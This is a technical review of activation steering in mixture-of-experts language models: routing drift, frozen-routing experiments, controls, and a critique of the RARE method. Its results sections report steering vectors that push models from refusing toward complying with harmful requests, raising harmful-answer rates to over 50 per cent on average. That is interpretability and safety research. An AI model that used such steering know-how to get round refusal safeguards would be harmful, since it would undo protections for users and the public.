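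| Vector | Layers with clean routing | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| present | only the first router that the vector reaches | the steering effect without that router's changes, while later routers still respond |
| present | all layers | the steering effect without any rerouting |
| present | all layers except one | the effect of rerouting at that layer on steered states, when compared with freezing all layers |
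| absent | all layers except one, which uses the steered run's routing | the effect of the same rerouting on clean states |

The last row is path patching in the strict sense. It isolates the path from the vector through one router to the output, because every other router keeps its clean routing and the vector itself is absent. Freezing a single layer in an otherwise ordinary steered run is a weaker test, because routing in later layers can change in response and may compensate for the freeze.

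Evidence from another kind of intervention suggests that these later routing changes matter. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares the effects of replacing experts when later routers can change their selections and when those selections are fixed. A derivative-based prediction method handled the fixed case easily. When later selections could change, the method needed an explicit correction for rerouting, and sampling the derivatives more densely did little to reduce the error.

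Testing every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B separately takes 48 runs per prompt, while testing blocks of eight layers takes six. Athmaram and colleagues used eight-layer windows in their experiments on forcing experts associated with a topic. Only the two middle windows affected religious words, raising their probability to 3.5 and 8.4 times that with random experts. The windows were all the same width, which ruled out the explanation that the middle layers mattered only because there were more of them.

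The run with all layers frozen remains necessary for measuring the total, because single-layer effects need not add up to it.

### Prompt tokens and answer tokens

If the researcher adds the vector only while the model generates its answer, the model processes the prompt as in the clean run, so the routing there doesn't need to be frozen. If she also adds the vector while the model processes the prompt, she has to decide whether to freeze that routing too.

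The choice of which tokens' routing to freeze matters because of attention. A model stores keys and values for every token it has processed, and later tokens read from this cache. As Ma and colleagues point out, the routing of earlier tokens determines what the cache contains. If a researcher freezes routing for the answer but not the prompt, the steering vector may still send prompt tokens to different experts and so change the keys and values that the answer tokens read. She would then count this influence as part of the effect at frozen routing, even though it comes from rerouting.

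Freezing the routing for both the prompt and the response avoids the error. Freezing each separately as well shows where rerouting matters. If freezing only the prompt's routing restores most of a lost steering effect, then most of the loss comes from rerouting while the model reads the prompt.

The routing record also has to cover the steps when the vector is active. In their truthfulness experiments, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector only during the first five decoding steps. Later tokens received no vector but could still attend to the altered keys and values, so their routing could change too. A full freeze would therefore have to continue to the end of the text.

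### When the model writes its own text

Suppose the unsteered model begins a reply with "Thanks for your message", while the steered model begins with "We are grateful". Copying the routing by position would send "are", the second token of the steered reply, to the experts chosen for "for". From the first different word onwards, the experts would no longer be the ones the unsteered model would choose for the same text, so the run would test the effect of mismatched experts.

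The reference routing has to come from an unsteered pass over the text that the steered model has actually written. The researcher repeats this for every new token:

```
text = prompt
repeat until the answer ends:
    _, r0 = run(text, 0)                  # unsteered, on the steered text
    next  = token sampled from the steered run on text, recorded = r0
    text  = text + next
```

Each pass keeps its own cache and processes only the newest token at each step, so generation takes about twice as much computation as usual. The caches must stay separate. If the reference pass reads keys and values from the steered pass, the vector influences its hidden states, and its routing is no longer that of the unsteered model. Many inference programs reuse the cache when two requests begin with the same words, so the researcher should turn this feature off or make sure that steered and unsteered requests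 don't share a cache.

Ma and colleagues faced a related problem, which occurs when training updates the model's parameters halfway through an answer. The program then processes the first half again, producing a second routing record for the same tokens. Joining the old record of the first half to the new record of the second half is simple but inconsistent, because the model wrote the second half while reading a cache produced under the new routing. One of the three solutions they list is to replay the old routing when reprocessing the first half.

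The reference pass slightly changes the meaning of clean routing, which is now the routing the unsteered model would use for text it might never have written. Because both passes use the same text, any difference between the live and reference routing on a given token comes from the vector rather than from different words.

### Scoring fixed text and free generation

Using fixed text avoids the reference problem. The researcher chooses the replies in advance and measures the probability the model assigns to them in each run. For formality, the score could be the average log-probability per token of a formal reply minus that of a casual reply to the same message. She records clean routing separately for each reply. All four runs then process the same tokens, sampling adds no randomness, and even small changes can show up in the score.

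Zhang and colleagues used fixed answers for two of their three tasks. For truthfulness, they counted the questions on which the true answer was more probable than every false one. For factual editing, they counted the cases in which a new object, such as a different city, became more probable than the original. For harmfulness, they classified the answers the models wrote, so the reference problem arises only in that task.

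The number of successes does not change if steering raises a true answer from far behind the leading false one to just behind it. The success rate is also imprecise in small samples. With 200 questions and a rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. It is therefore better to report the difference in log-probability alongside the count.

The main weakness of fixed text is that the model never continues from its own output, so a small shift in the first sentence can't lead to a very different second one. Fixed text can also show that a vector makes a formal reply more probable even when the model still wouldn't write one. Free generation measures the behaviour a user would see, but the frozen and ordinary steered runs soon produce different texts, so they can be compared only by their overall rates, not token by token.

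A third option combines the two. The model writes answers under ordinary steering, and the researcher uses them as fixed text for all four runs. She should then repeat the runs with answers from the clean model, because a result that holds for only one set of texts may depend on the wording. Free generation can then test whether the effect is large enough to change what the model writes.

### Controls

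A difference between the frozen and ordinary steered runs can have causes other than routing. Five controls cover the main ones:

| Control | Expected result | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a run's own routing | the same output as before | an error in the recording or overwriting code |
| Add a random vector of equal norm | little change in the behaviour | any disturbance of this size has the same effect |
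| Replay routing from an unrelated prompt | worse steering than with the matching routing | any fixed routing would work equally well |
| Tune the strength separately for free and frozen routing | the difference remains | the chosen strength suited only one of them |
| Repeat the clean run | few changes in selection | numerical noise looks like routing drift |

The first step should be to replay the clean and steered runs, each with its own recorded routing. This check would expose errors such as recording the tokens one position off or normalising the gate weights twice. *Direct GPU Energy Measurements of Batch-Level Sharing in Mixture-of-Experts and Recurrent Models* (Pina and De Silva, 2026) reports a similar check on a modified MoE layer, which reproduced the original model's logits exactly when no routing rule was active.

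Their experiment also shows several controls working together. They wanted tokens in the same batch to share experts, which saves energy, and tried to achieve this in OLMoE by adding a vector to the input of each MoE block. They calculated the vector from the router's weights so that it would push tokens towards popular experts. In one comparison, with 64 texts in a batch, they measured the KL divergence from the unmodified model's predictions:

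| Condition | Tokens with changed experts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added for router and experts | 65% | 0.040 |
| Vector added for the router only | 65% | 0.043 |
| Vector added, original eight experts kept | 0% | 0.009 |
| Random vector of equal norm | 8% | 0.004 |

Nearly all of the change in predictions appeared when only the router received the vector, and much less appeared when the original experts stayed in place. This is unsurprising for a vector designed to change routing, and it is little evidence about vectors for formality or truthfulness. Pina and De Silva also recalculated their vector for each token, whereas a steering vector is fixed. Their study is a useful example of the experimental design, but KL divergence measures only how much the predictions changed, not whether they moved towards an intended behaviour.

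The random vector in this experiment had the same norm as the designed vector but changed the selected experts for far fewer tokens, so vectors of equal norm do not necessarily change routing equally. A researcher can add a second random vector and increase its strength until it changes as many selections as the steering vector does. If the steering vector then fails under free routing while this random vector leaves the model's other abilities intact, the number of changed selections cannot explain the failure.

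Using the routing from an unrelated prompt tests whether the particular experts matter. The two texts need the same number of tokens, and the forced experts will often suit the new text poorly. If steering recovers just as well with this routing, the recovery cannot depend on the original experts. A milder version replaces the recorded experts with random ones that are similar in other ways. Athmaram and colleagues tried random experts matched to the religion expert by how often the router selects them or by the size of their output, and neither kind reproduced the religion expert's effect.

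The strength needs to be tuned separately for free and frozen routing because they can respond to it differently, as in the earlier example where the output rose and then suddenly dropped. Zhang and colleagues used the same strength to compare steering with and without RARE's protection of the routing. They chose it by success on a validation set, and the validation scores closely match those of the protected method on Mixtral, which suggests that they tuned it with protection on. The unprotected version might have done better at another strength, so the comparison could overstate the benefit of protection. Plotting the results over the whole range of strengths would show whether it does.

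Stronger steering usually does more damage to the rest of the model's behaviour, so the best setting for each condition should also stay within a common limit on side effects. Pina and De Silva compared their methods at the best settings that kept the KL divergence within 0.05. A steering study could similarly limit KL divergence on neutral text.

Numerical noise alone can change many expert selections. When Ma and colleagues ran identical text through two programs with the same Qwen3-30B-A3B parameters, about 10 per cent of the routers made different selections, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can vary with the program, the hardware and the number of texts in a batch. Repeating the clean run under the same conditions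 as the steered run shows how many selections change without steering, and only changes beyond that level can be attributed to the vector.

### Recomputing a single router

A cheaper test recalculates the output of one router and discards the result, leaving the rest of the run unchanged. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, used this method to find out how much their routers relied on an additional input. They built small MoE models from SmolLM2 and Gemma in which each router reads the usual hidden state x and a separate routing state s, which the experts never receive. The router logits are:

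z(λ) = Wₓx + λWₛs + b

Wₓ and Wₛ are the router's weights for the two inputs, and b is a constant. Setting λ to 1 gives the normal logits, and lowering it to 0 removes the routing state's contribution. Javat and Kazakov held x and s fixed, varied λ and recorded whether the top two experts changed, without rerunning the later layers. Removing the contribution changed the selection in 87.6 per cent of decisions in the SmolLM2 models and 69.9 per cent in the Gemma models, averaged over three training runs each.

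The same test works for a steering vector in an ordinary MoE model. The researcher takes the hidden states from a clean run, adds αv to a copy that goes only to the router, and counts the expert selections that change. This takes one small matrix multiplication per layer and strength, so she can test many strengths without rerunning the model. At layers after the steered one, the count measures only the vector's direct effect on routing and excludes the effects of changes it would cause in earlier layers. Comparing the count with the live routing of a full steered run shows how much of the routing drift comes from those earlier changes.

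The local test cannot show whether a changed selection affects behaviour, because nothing after the router runs with the new experts. To test this, Javat and Kazakov used a second intervention in which they removed one layer's update to the routing state, let the model recompute everything after it, and measured the changes in later routing and in the predicted next token. The size of an update's direct contribution to a router's decision predicted these effects less well than a score that also accounted for how sensitive that decision was to the update.

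## How routing differs between topics and between behaviours

Observational studies are simpler than frozen-routing experiments, which intervene on a steered model. They only record which experts an unsteered model uses for different texts. If a model uses nearly the same experts for formal and casual replies, it could switch between the two styles without rerouting, so a steering vector for formality wouldn't need to change the routing either. Zhang and colleagues make this argument about refusal, citing evidence that routing differs much less between behaviours than between topics.

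### Measuring the difference between two routings

Researchers mainly use two measures. Expert overlap counts the experts that two texts share. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the router's full probability distributions, including the experts it doesn't select. For distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ)

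The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no expert in common. Zhang and colleagues appear to use base-2 logarithms, because they report one value of 0.7072 and the maximum with natural logarithms would be 0.69.

Routing can select different experts even when the divergence is low. In the earlier example with four experts, steering at double strength changed the probabilities from 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 to 0.63, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.03. The divergence is only 0.02, but expert 3 has replaced expert 2, so the overlap is one expert out of two.

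Both measures also depend on how the researcher combines tokens. For overlap, Zhang and colleagues add up the routing weights over all the tokens of a text, list the eight experts with the largest totals in each layer, and count how many appear on both texts' lists. These totals ignore token order. If one text uses expert 1 in its first half and expert 2 in its second, and another text does the reverse, their overlap is complete even though they never use the same expert at the same position. For divergence, Zhang and colleagues compare individual tokens and then average over tokens and layers, which can hide a brief change. If the routing changes completely for two tokens in a hundred and not at all for the rest, the mean is 0.02.

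Pooling can still be sensible. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) pooled routing weights over whole passages because the tokens of a text and its translation don't line up and the weights vary strongly from token to token. They also adjusted the divergence because routers generally become more decisive in later layers, which would otherwise distort comparisons between layers.

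### Refusing and complying with the same request

In their first probe, Zhang and colleagues fed each model harmful requests, each followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer. As a control, they compared refusals of different requests. They counted only the answer tokens, which matters because the request is routed the same way in both cases. The last column of overlaps below gives the number of experts that two random lists of eight would share on average, which is 64 divided by the total number of experts.

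| Model | Overlap: refusal and compliance, same request | Overlap: refusals, different requests | Overlap by chance | JSD: same request | JSD: different requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.92 | 5.34 | 2.0 | 0.0434 | 0.2466 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.5 | 0.0135 | 0.3491 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 1.0 | 0.0054 | 0.0309 |

In all three models, changing the request altered the routing more than changing the behaviour did, though for Qwen3 the difference in overlap is less than half an expert. Refusals of different requests also share far more experts than chance would predict. One likely reason is that they are worded similarly. Another is that the models may rely mainly on a small set of experts whatever the text, as *MoE Lens* (2026) found for certain MoE models. The list of eight is also long for gpt-oss-20b, since it covers a quarter of the model's experts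 and each token uses only four.

The two measures disagree about Qwen3, which has the smallest gap in overlap and the largest in divergence. The low divergences between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request are also puzzling. Those two answers have different words at most positions, while refusals of different requests often begin alike, so a position-by-position comparison might be expected to show lower divergence between the refusals. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they aligned answers with different words and lengths, so the overlap figures are easier to interpret, despite the pooling.

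A useful control, still missing, would compare two differently worded refusals of the same request. If the two refusals shared about as many experts as a refusal and a compliant answer do, the remaining routing differences would come from wording. If they shared clearly more, some of the routing would depend on the behaviour.

The design also cannot show which experts lead the model to refuse or comply. A model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, and the routing up to that point is identical in both cases because the prompt is identical. The researchers supplied every word after that, so the probe measures only how the model processes a refusal or a compliant answer it has been given.

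### Adding a refusal prefix and changing the intent

The second probe used harmless requests, either programming problems or Cherokee–English translation tasks. Zhang and colleagues began each request with a fixed text meant to make the model refuse, then compared the routing of the request's own tokens with and without this prefix.

| Comparison | JSD |
|---|---|
| Coding requests, with and without the prefix | 0.0098 |
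| Translation requests, with and without the prefix | 0.0346 |
| Coding and translation, both with the prefix | 0.3379 |
| Coding and translation, neither with the prefix | 0.4149 |
| Coding and harmful requests | 0.5217 |
| Translation and harmful requests | 0.7072 |

These values are from the paper's table. Its main text lists the two smallest in the opposite order. Either way, switching tasks changed the routing at least nine times as much as adding the prefix.

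That ratio probably exaggerates the difference between topic and behaviour. The pairs with and without the prefix contain the same words, while the coding and translation requests differ in both words and language. A router that responded mostly to individual words would produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues don't name the model. They also report no refusal rates for these prompts, so it is unclear how often the prefix changed the behaviour.

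The third probe compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites that had a similar topic and structure. For example, a request for plans to turn a city into ruins became one for plans to build a beautiful city. The divergence between matched requests was 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.2282 for random pairs of harmless ones. Changing a few words produced more than 40 per cent of the divergence between unrelated requests. To measure how much of that comes from the change in intent, a researcher could change the same number of words without changing whether the request is harmful, for instance by asking for plans to paint the city instead of plans to build it.

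The second and third probes record routing only while the model reads the request, and that routing can be a poor guide to its routing while it answers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave the MoE model Ling-mini pairs of related prompts, including requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The model used nearly the same experts while reading both prompts in a pair. While it answered, its routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt routing didn't predict which.

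None of the three probes compares true answers with false ones, edited facts with original ones, or formal replies with casual ones. The claim that behaviour leaves routing largely unchanged is therefore based only on refusal and harmful intent.

### What the router responds to

Because the router is a linear map R, the logits of two tokens with normalised states x and x′ differ by R(x − x′), so similar states must produce similar logits. Wang and colleagues derived a tighter bound on this difference and confirmed the pattern in five models. However, two very different states can also have the same logits if R maps their difference to zero.

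Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, used the same linearity to split each state into two parts:

x = x_visible + x_blind, where R x_blind = 0

The visible part of the hidden state lies in the directions spanned by the router's rows and fully determines the logits. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 numbers in its hidden state but only 128 experts per layer, so at least 1,920 independent directions are invisible to each router. The selected experts process both parts, so a change in the invisible part could alter behaviour without changing the routing at that layer.

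Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on each part. In all six models, information about a token's language, identity and position lay mainly in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. The router cannot read the blind part, but probes on it still predicted the token's top expert at the current layer about 67 per cent of the time, because its contents are correlated with the visible part. A feature can therefore predict which expert runs without influencing the choice, which limits what any observational study of routing can show.

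The separation holds for only one layer at a time. The visible part predicted the next layer's top expert with about 35 per cent accuracy, and the blind part with 65 to 75 per cent. Ye and colleagues infer that the experts turn information the current router does not use into the signal that the next router uses. A steering vector that has no effect on one router can therefore still change routing in later layers.

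*Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces where that signal comes from. With the normalisation factor held fixed, each expert's logit is a sum of contributions from the token's initial representation and the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper measures a component's influence by how much its contribution varies across experts, because adding the same amount to every expert's logit doesn't change their ranking.

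In the four models Li and colleagues studied, the token's initial representation affected routing mainly in the first few layers. After that, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually had more influence than those of attention. A few experts affected routing throughout much of the model. In OLMoE, they removed each layer-1 expert's contribution to later routers, one expert at a time (they count layers from 0). Removing expert 9's contribution changed the ranking of the top experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than removing any other expert's.

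The results of Bandarkar and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared English passages with their translations and found that routing differed most in the first and last layers and least in the middle. When they compared mathematical or medical text with general text, the pattern was reversed and weaker, with the largest differences in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues report an average over all layers, which can hide such patterns. In that average, a behaviour that changed routing in only a few middle layers would look almost the same as one that didn't change it at all.

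### How far routing follows topic

In all of these studies, individual words mattered most in the early layers and context mattered more later. Wang and colleagues found that the first layer of gpt-oss-20b used many of the same experts for "apple" in everyday and programming contexts, while later layers shared fewer. In a model with 1,024 experts per layer, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that "bank" shared only 14 per cent of its experts between a river and a finance context at the first two steps measured, and 33 per cent at the third. This one example illustrates the effect of context but doesn't show how large it usually is.

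Studies disagree about whether a topic has its own experts. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) broke hidden states down into many narrow features and found the 20 that best predicted each expert's selection. They then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert devoted to one topic would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would span about 16.6 groups. The experts' features spanned an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Experts also received text from different sources roughly in proportion to each source's share of the corpus.

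Bandarkar and colleagues did find experts that models select much more often for mathematics or medicine than for general text, although selection rates for most experts differed little. Both results can be true if a few experts specialise strongly in one topic and the others process fragments of many topics.

Ye and colleagues argue that a token's path across layers reflects its meaning. In the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path often had related meanings in different languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents. They followed only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, although the model selects four. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes groupings that are more grammatical, with paths for punctuation, people's names and verbs of speech. "Topic" is thus an imprecise name for what determines routing, which also depends on a word's function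 in the sentence.

Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against topic being the main influence on routing. They took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems written by 60 different models, and recorded which experts three MoE models used to process them. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 per cent of the routing. They then measured the overlap between two solutions by dividing the number of experts in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap was about 60 per cent for solutions to the same problem by different models, no higher than for solutions to different problems by the same model. If every set had eight experts, a 60 per cent overlap would mean that two solutions shared six, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues found for refusals of different requests.

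How a text is written can therefore affect routing as much as the problem it addresses, at least within mathematics. Behaviours such as formality and format change the wording of the whole answer, so the high routing overlap between refusal and compliance may not carry over to them.

### From similar routing to the effect of a steering vector

High overlap supports only the conclusion that a model can process two behaviours with nearly the same experts. Zhang and colleagues note that their results do not rule out experts associated with a behaviour. An overlap of 7.18 out of 8 in Qwen3 leaves 0.82 experts different per layer, or about 39 over the model's 48 layers. A single expert in OLMoE strongly influences later routing, so even the smaller differences in gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite could matter. Only replacing or restoring the experts that differ would show whether the differences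 matter.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that one expert can apply several separate transformations, depending on the input, so two texts could share an expert that processes them differently. If refusal and compliance differ in this way, we would expect them to share experts, because the change would come from expert computation. But unrelated texts can also have high expert overlap. Wang and colleagues found that in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model was reading them. When they removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, the model predicted prompts almost as well as before but predicted answers much worse.

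Zhang and colleagues argue that steering should preserve the model's routes because refusals and compliant answers take similar routes in natural text. The largest gap in this argument is that a steering vector may produce hidden states that neither a normal refusal nor a normal compliant answer would. The router can then select experts that the model uses for neither behaviour. The similarity is also compatible with harmless routing drift, because the new experts might respond to the vector as well as the old ones.

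## Steering with the original routing kept in place

If routing drift harms steering, a steering vector should work better when the model keeps its original routing. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Mixtral by freezing the routing to that of a run without steering, and on all six of their models by applying RARE, which removes the part of the steering vector that the router can read. Steering improved greatly in both experiments, but neither had the controls needed to show how much of the improvement came from routing.

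### Frozen routing on Mixtral

Four steering methods succeeded an average of 9.5 per cent of the time when steering could change Mixtral's routing, and 51.8 per cent of the time when the model kept its original routing. This is the most direct published test of whether changes in routing can suppress a steering effect.

However, the paper describes the comparison very briefly. The results appear in a figure, and the text doesn't name the four methods. They may well be soft prompt tuning, RepE, contrastive activation addition and activation scaling, which the paper's survey of earlier work calls "representative", the same word the caption uses for the four methods. The text also doesn't specify which behaviour counted as success, how many prompts the test used, or whether the researchers froze the gate weights along with the expert indices. If the models wrote their own answers, the clean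 routing must have come from a reference pass, which the text doesn't describe either.

Unsteered Mixtral complied with 12.0 per cent of harmful requests. If success meant complying with such a request, as in the paper's other experiments on Mixtral, steering with free routing would have had a total effect of −2.5 points, compared with +39.8 points for steering with frozen routing. The changed routing would therefore have cancelled the whole benefit of the vectors.

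The rate of 9.5 per cent is surprisingly low. In the paper's main comparison, RepE raised Mixtral's rate to 19.5 per cent with free routing. If RepE was one of the four methods and performed equally well here, the other three averaged only about 6 per cent, half the unsteered rate. Vectors that had no effect would have left the rate near 12 per cent, so the lower rate suggests that steering garbled the text or made the model refuse more often.

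Zhang and colleagues do not report a transplanted run, or a frozen run that uses routing from an unrelated prompt, so it is unclear whether Mixtral needed its own clean routing or just a routing that the vector could not change.

### Removing what the router can read

RARE preserves routing by changing the steering vector. Like the hidden state, this vector is the sum of a part in the space spanned by the router's rows (the row space) and a part perpendicular to that space. Only the part in the row space can affect the router's output.

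Let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the row space, and let u be the steering vector with its strength already included. The part of u that the router can read is QQᵀu. RARE removes it and adds the rest:

x′ = x + Πu, where Π = I − QQᵀ, so that Rx′ = Rx

This protects the router only at the layer where the vector is added, and later routing can still drift. At a chosen set of protected layers, RARE therefore compares the steered state x′ with the state x⁰ from a clean run and corrects it:

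x̃ = x⁰ + Π(x′ − x⁰), so that Rx̃ = Rx⁰

The part of the corrected state that affects the router's logits comes from the clean run, and the rest comes from the steered run. The logits, selected experts and gate weights therefore match those of the clean run. Zhang and colleagues applied this correction in 22 of Mixtral's 32 layers, 37 of the 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 20 of the 24 in gpt-oss-20b, choosing the layers where the logits differed most between the two runs. Routing in the remaining layers could still change.

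The earlier example with two experts shows how projection differs from frozen routing. The clean state was (1, 0.8, 0), the vector was (0, 0.4, 0.5), and the router read the first two components. Projection removes the 0.4 and leaves (0, 0, 0.5):

| Run | Logits used for selection | Input to the expert | Selected expert | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 0.8 | (1, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 1.6 |
| Steered, free routing | 1, 1.2 | (1, 1.2, 0.5) | 2 | 1.1 |
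| Steered, frozen routing | 1, 0.8 | (1, 1.2, 0.5) | 1 | 2.9 |
| Steered, projected vector | 1, 0.8 | (1, 0.8, 0.5) | 1 | 2.1 |

Frozen routing and projection both keep the token with expert 1. Their outputs differ by 0.8 because, under frozen routing, expert 1 also responds to the component that projection removes. Frozen routing measures the effect of the whole vector under clean routing, while projection measures only that of the remaining part. If the removed component had lowered expert 1's output, projection would have given the higher output.

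Projection also removes slightly more than it needs to, because adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the selection nor the gate weights. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*. They subtract the average of the router's rows from each row, which leaves only the directions that change the logits relative to one another. In all four models they studied, this left one direction fewer than the number of experts.

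In the example, only the difference between the first two components of the state affects routing. Removing just that direction turns the vector into (0.2, 0.2, 0.5). The logits become 1.2 and 1.0, with the same gap as before, and expert 1 produces 2 × 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. This projection preserves the routing as well as RARE's does, but the vector has almost twice the effect, 0.9 instead of 0.5.

The interpretation of RARE also depends on where the vector enters the model. Zhang and colleagues define their steered state as the router's input, but they don't say whether they also add the vector to the residual stream. If they don't add it there, the vector has no direct path around the experts at that layer. Any effect must then begin with expert computation, including that of shared experts where a model has them, although it can spread through attention and the residual stream afterwards.

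### The same vector with and without protection

Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment to isolate the benefit of protecting the routing. They steered each model towards complying with harmful requests, with and without RARE's projection and correction, and kept the contrasting examples, steered layers and strength the same. An automatic classifier judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer:

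| Model | Unsteered | Steered, free routing | Steered, protected routing | Gain from protection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 8.5 | 13.5 | 77.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.0 | 15.5 | 73.0 | 57.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.0 | 19.5 | 59.0 | 39.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.5 | 9.5 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 6.5 | 9.5 | 35.0 | 25.5 |
| Phi-mini-MoE | 9.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Average | 8.9 | 14.6 | 53.3 | 38.7 |

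The individual rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit a test of 200 requests. If so, even the smallest gain is more than four standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

For this experiment, Zhang and colleagues built the vector with AffineGaussian, the strongest of five methods they tested with protected routing. It starts with the usual vector, the difference between the two means, then reshapes it according to how each set of examples varies around its own mean and restores its original length.

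When the steering vector was the ordinary difference between the means, protected routing produced an average rate of only 21.5 per cent. The rate was 6.5 per cent in gpt-oss-20b, the same as without steering, and 10.5 per cent in Phi-3.5-MoE. Protecting the routing was therefore not enough to make this vector work in those two models. The paper reports no free-routing results for this vector, so it is unclear whether protection helped at all.

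To check that RARE preserved the routing, Zhang and colleagues measured how far Mixtral's router logits moved from those of the clean run. They used the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of logits point in the same direction. These are the values for every other layer in the second half of the model:

| Layer | Free routing | Protected routing |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.038 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 19 | 0.048 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
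| 21 | 0.059 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 23 | 0.071 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25 | 0.112 | 4.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 27 | 0.119 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 29 | 0.108 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 31 | 0.090 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Without protection, the distance grew with depth until layer 27 and stayed fairly high afterwards. With protection, it was below 10⁻⁵ in most layers.

Across the 16 layers in the full table, the leading digits of the protected values rise with each layer, from 2.7 to 5.4, while the powers of ten jump between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³ in no clear order. Measurements would almost never produce this pattern by chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Zhang and colleagues disclose that a language model helped them organise results and draft tables, and that they verified its output. An error in preparing the table could explain the pattern, but confirming this would require the underlying data.

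Even accurate cosine distances would not show how many tokens changed experts, just as a low divergence does not. In the earlier example with four experts, steering at double strength gives a distance of 0.07, although expert 3 replaces expert 2. Adding 5 to each of the clean logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 gives a distance of 0.42 but leaves the routing unchanged.

The logit gap between the last selected expert and the first unselected one is more informative. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selection stays the same if every logit moves by less than half this gap. In the example the gap is 1. At single strength no logit moves by more than 0.4, so the selection cannot change. At double strength one logit moves by 0.8, so the guarantee no longer holds. Reporting how many tokens changed experts at each layer would have shown directly whether the free-routing vector disrupted expert selection.

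### Truthfulness and factual editing

Zhang and colleagues also applied RARE to truthfulness and factual editing, with 200 test cases for each. The averages over the six models, in per cent, are:

| Vector | Routing | Harmful compliance | True answer preferred | New fact preferred | Neighbouring fact kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | clean | 8.9 | 41.0 | 16.8 | 85.0 |
| RepE | free | 18.7 | 42.2 | 28.8 | 68.8 |
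| Difference of means | protected | 21.5 | 46.5 | 80.4 | 13.8 |
| Linear probe | protected | 19.6 | 51.5 | 87.3 | 24.9 |
| Low-rank | protected | 31.3 | 43.8 | 72.9 | 10.8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | protected | 38.0 | 55.8 | 94.8 | 39.5 |
| AffineGaussian | protected | 53.3 | 58.6 | 96.3 | 22.9 |

The linear probe's vector is perpendicular to a simple classifier's boundary between the two sets of examples. The low-rank method keeps only the part of the mean difference that lies along the examples' main directions of variation. Linear discriminant analysis gives less weight to dimensions that vary widely within each set.

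For truthfulness, Zhang and colleagues built the vector from true and false answers to 200 questions and tested it on 200 others. AffineGaussian raised the share of questions on which the true answer was the most probable by 12.5 to 23.5 percentage points, depending on the model. RepE raised the average by only 1.2 points, but it differs from RARE in more than routing. It also builds its vector differently, and the researchers ran it at its recommended settings but chose RARE's strength using validation data.

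The table shows how much the choice of vector matters. AffineGaussian beat RepE by 16.4 points on truthfulness, and it beat the ordinary difference of means by 12.1 points when both kept the original routing. The paper reports no truthfulness run with AffineGaussian and free routing, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gain over RepE came from preserving the routing.

Factual editing is meant to make a model prefer a new answer to one question while leaving related facts alone. For example, an edit might make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome without changing where it places the Louvre. Zhang and colleagues built a separate vector for each fact by pairing five rewordings of the question with both the new answer and the original. With AffineGaussian, the models preferred the new answer in 96.3 per cent of cases, but when asked a neighbouring question, they preferred the original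 answer in only 22.9 per cent.

Such a vector may make the new answer more probable whatever the question, so that the model also becomes more likely to place the Louvre in Rome. That would explain the high success rate and the loss of neighbouring facts. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem with steering meant to correct faulty reasoning. Tests on rules the models had already mastered showed that steering often pushed them towards particular labels instead of repairing the reasoning.

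The truthfulness results have no equivalent test. The vector could, for instance, favour cautious wording if the true answers in the dataset tend to be more cautious than the false ones. Testing the vector on questions whose true and false answers are worded alike would help rule this out.

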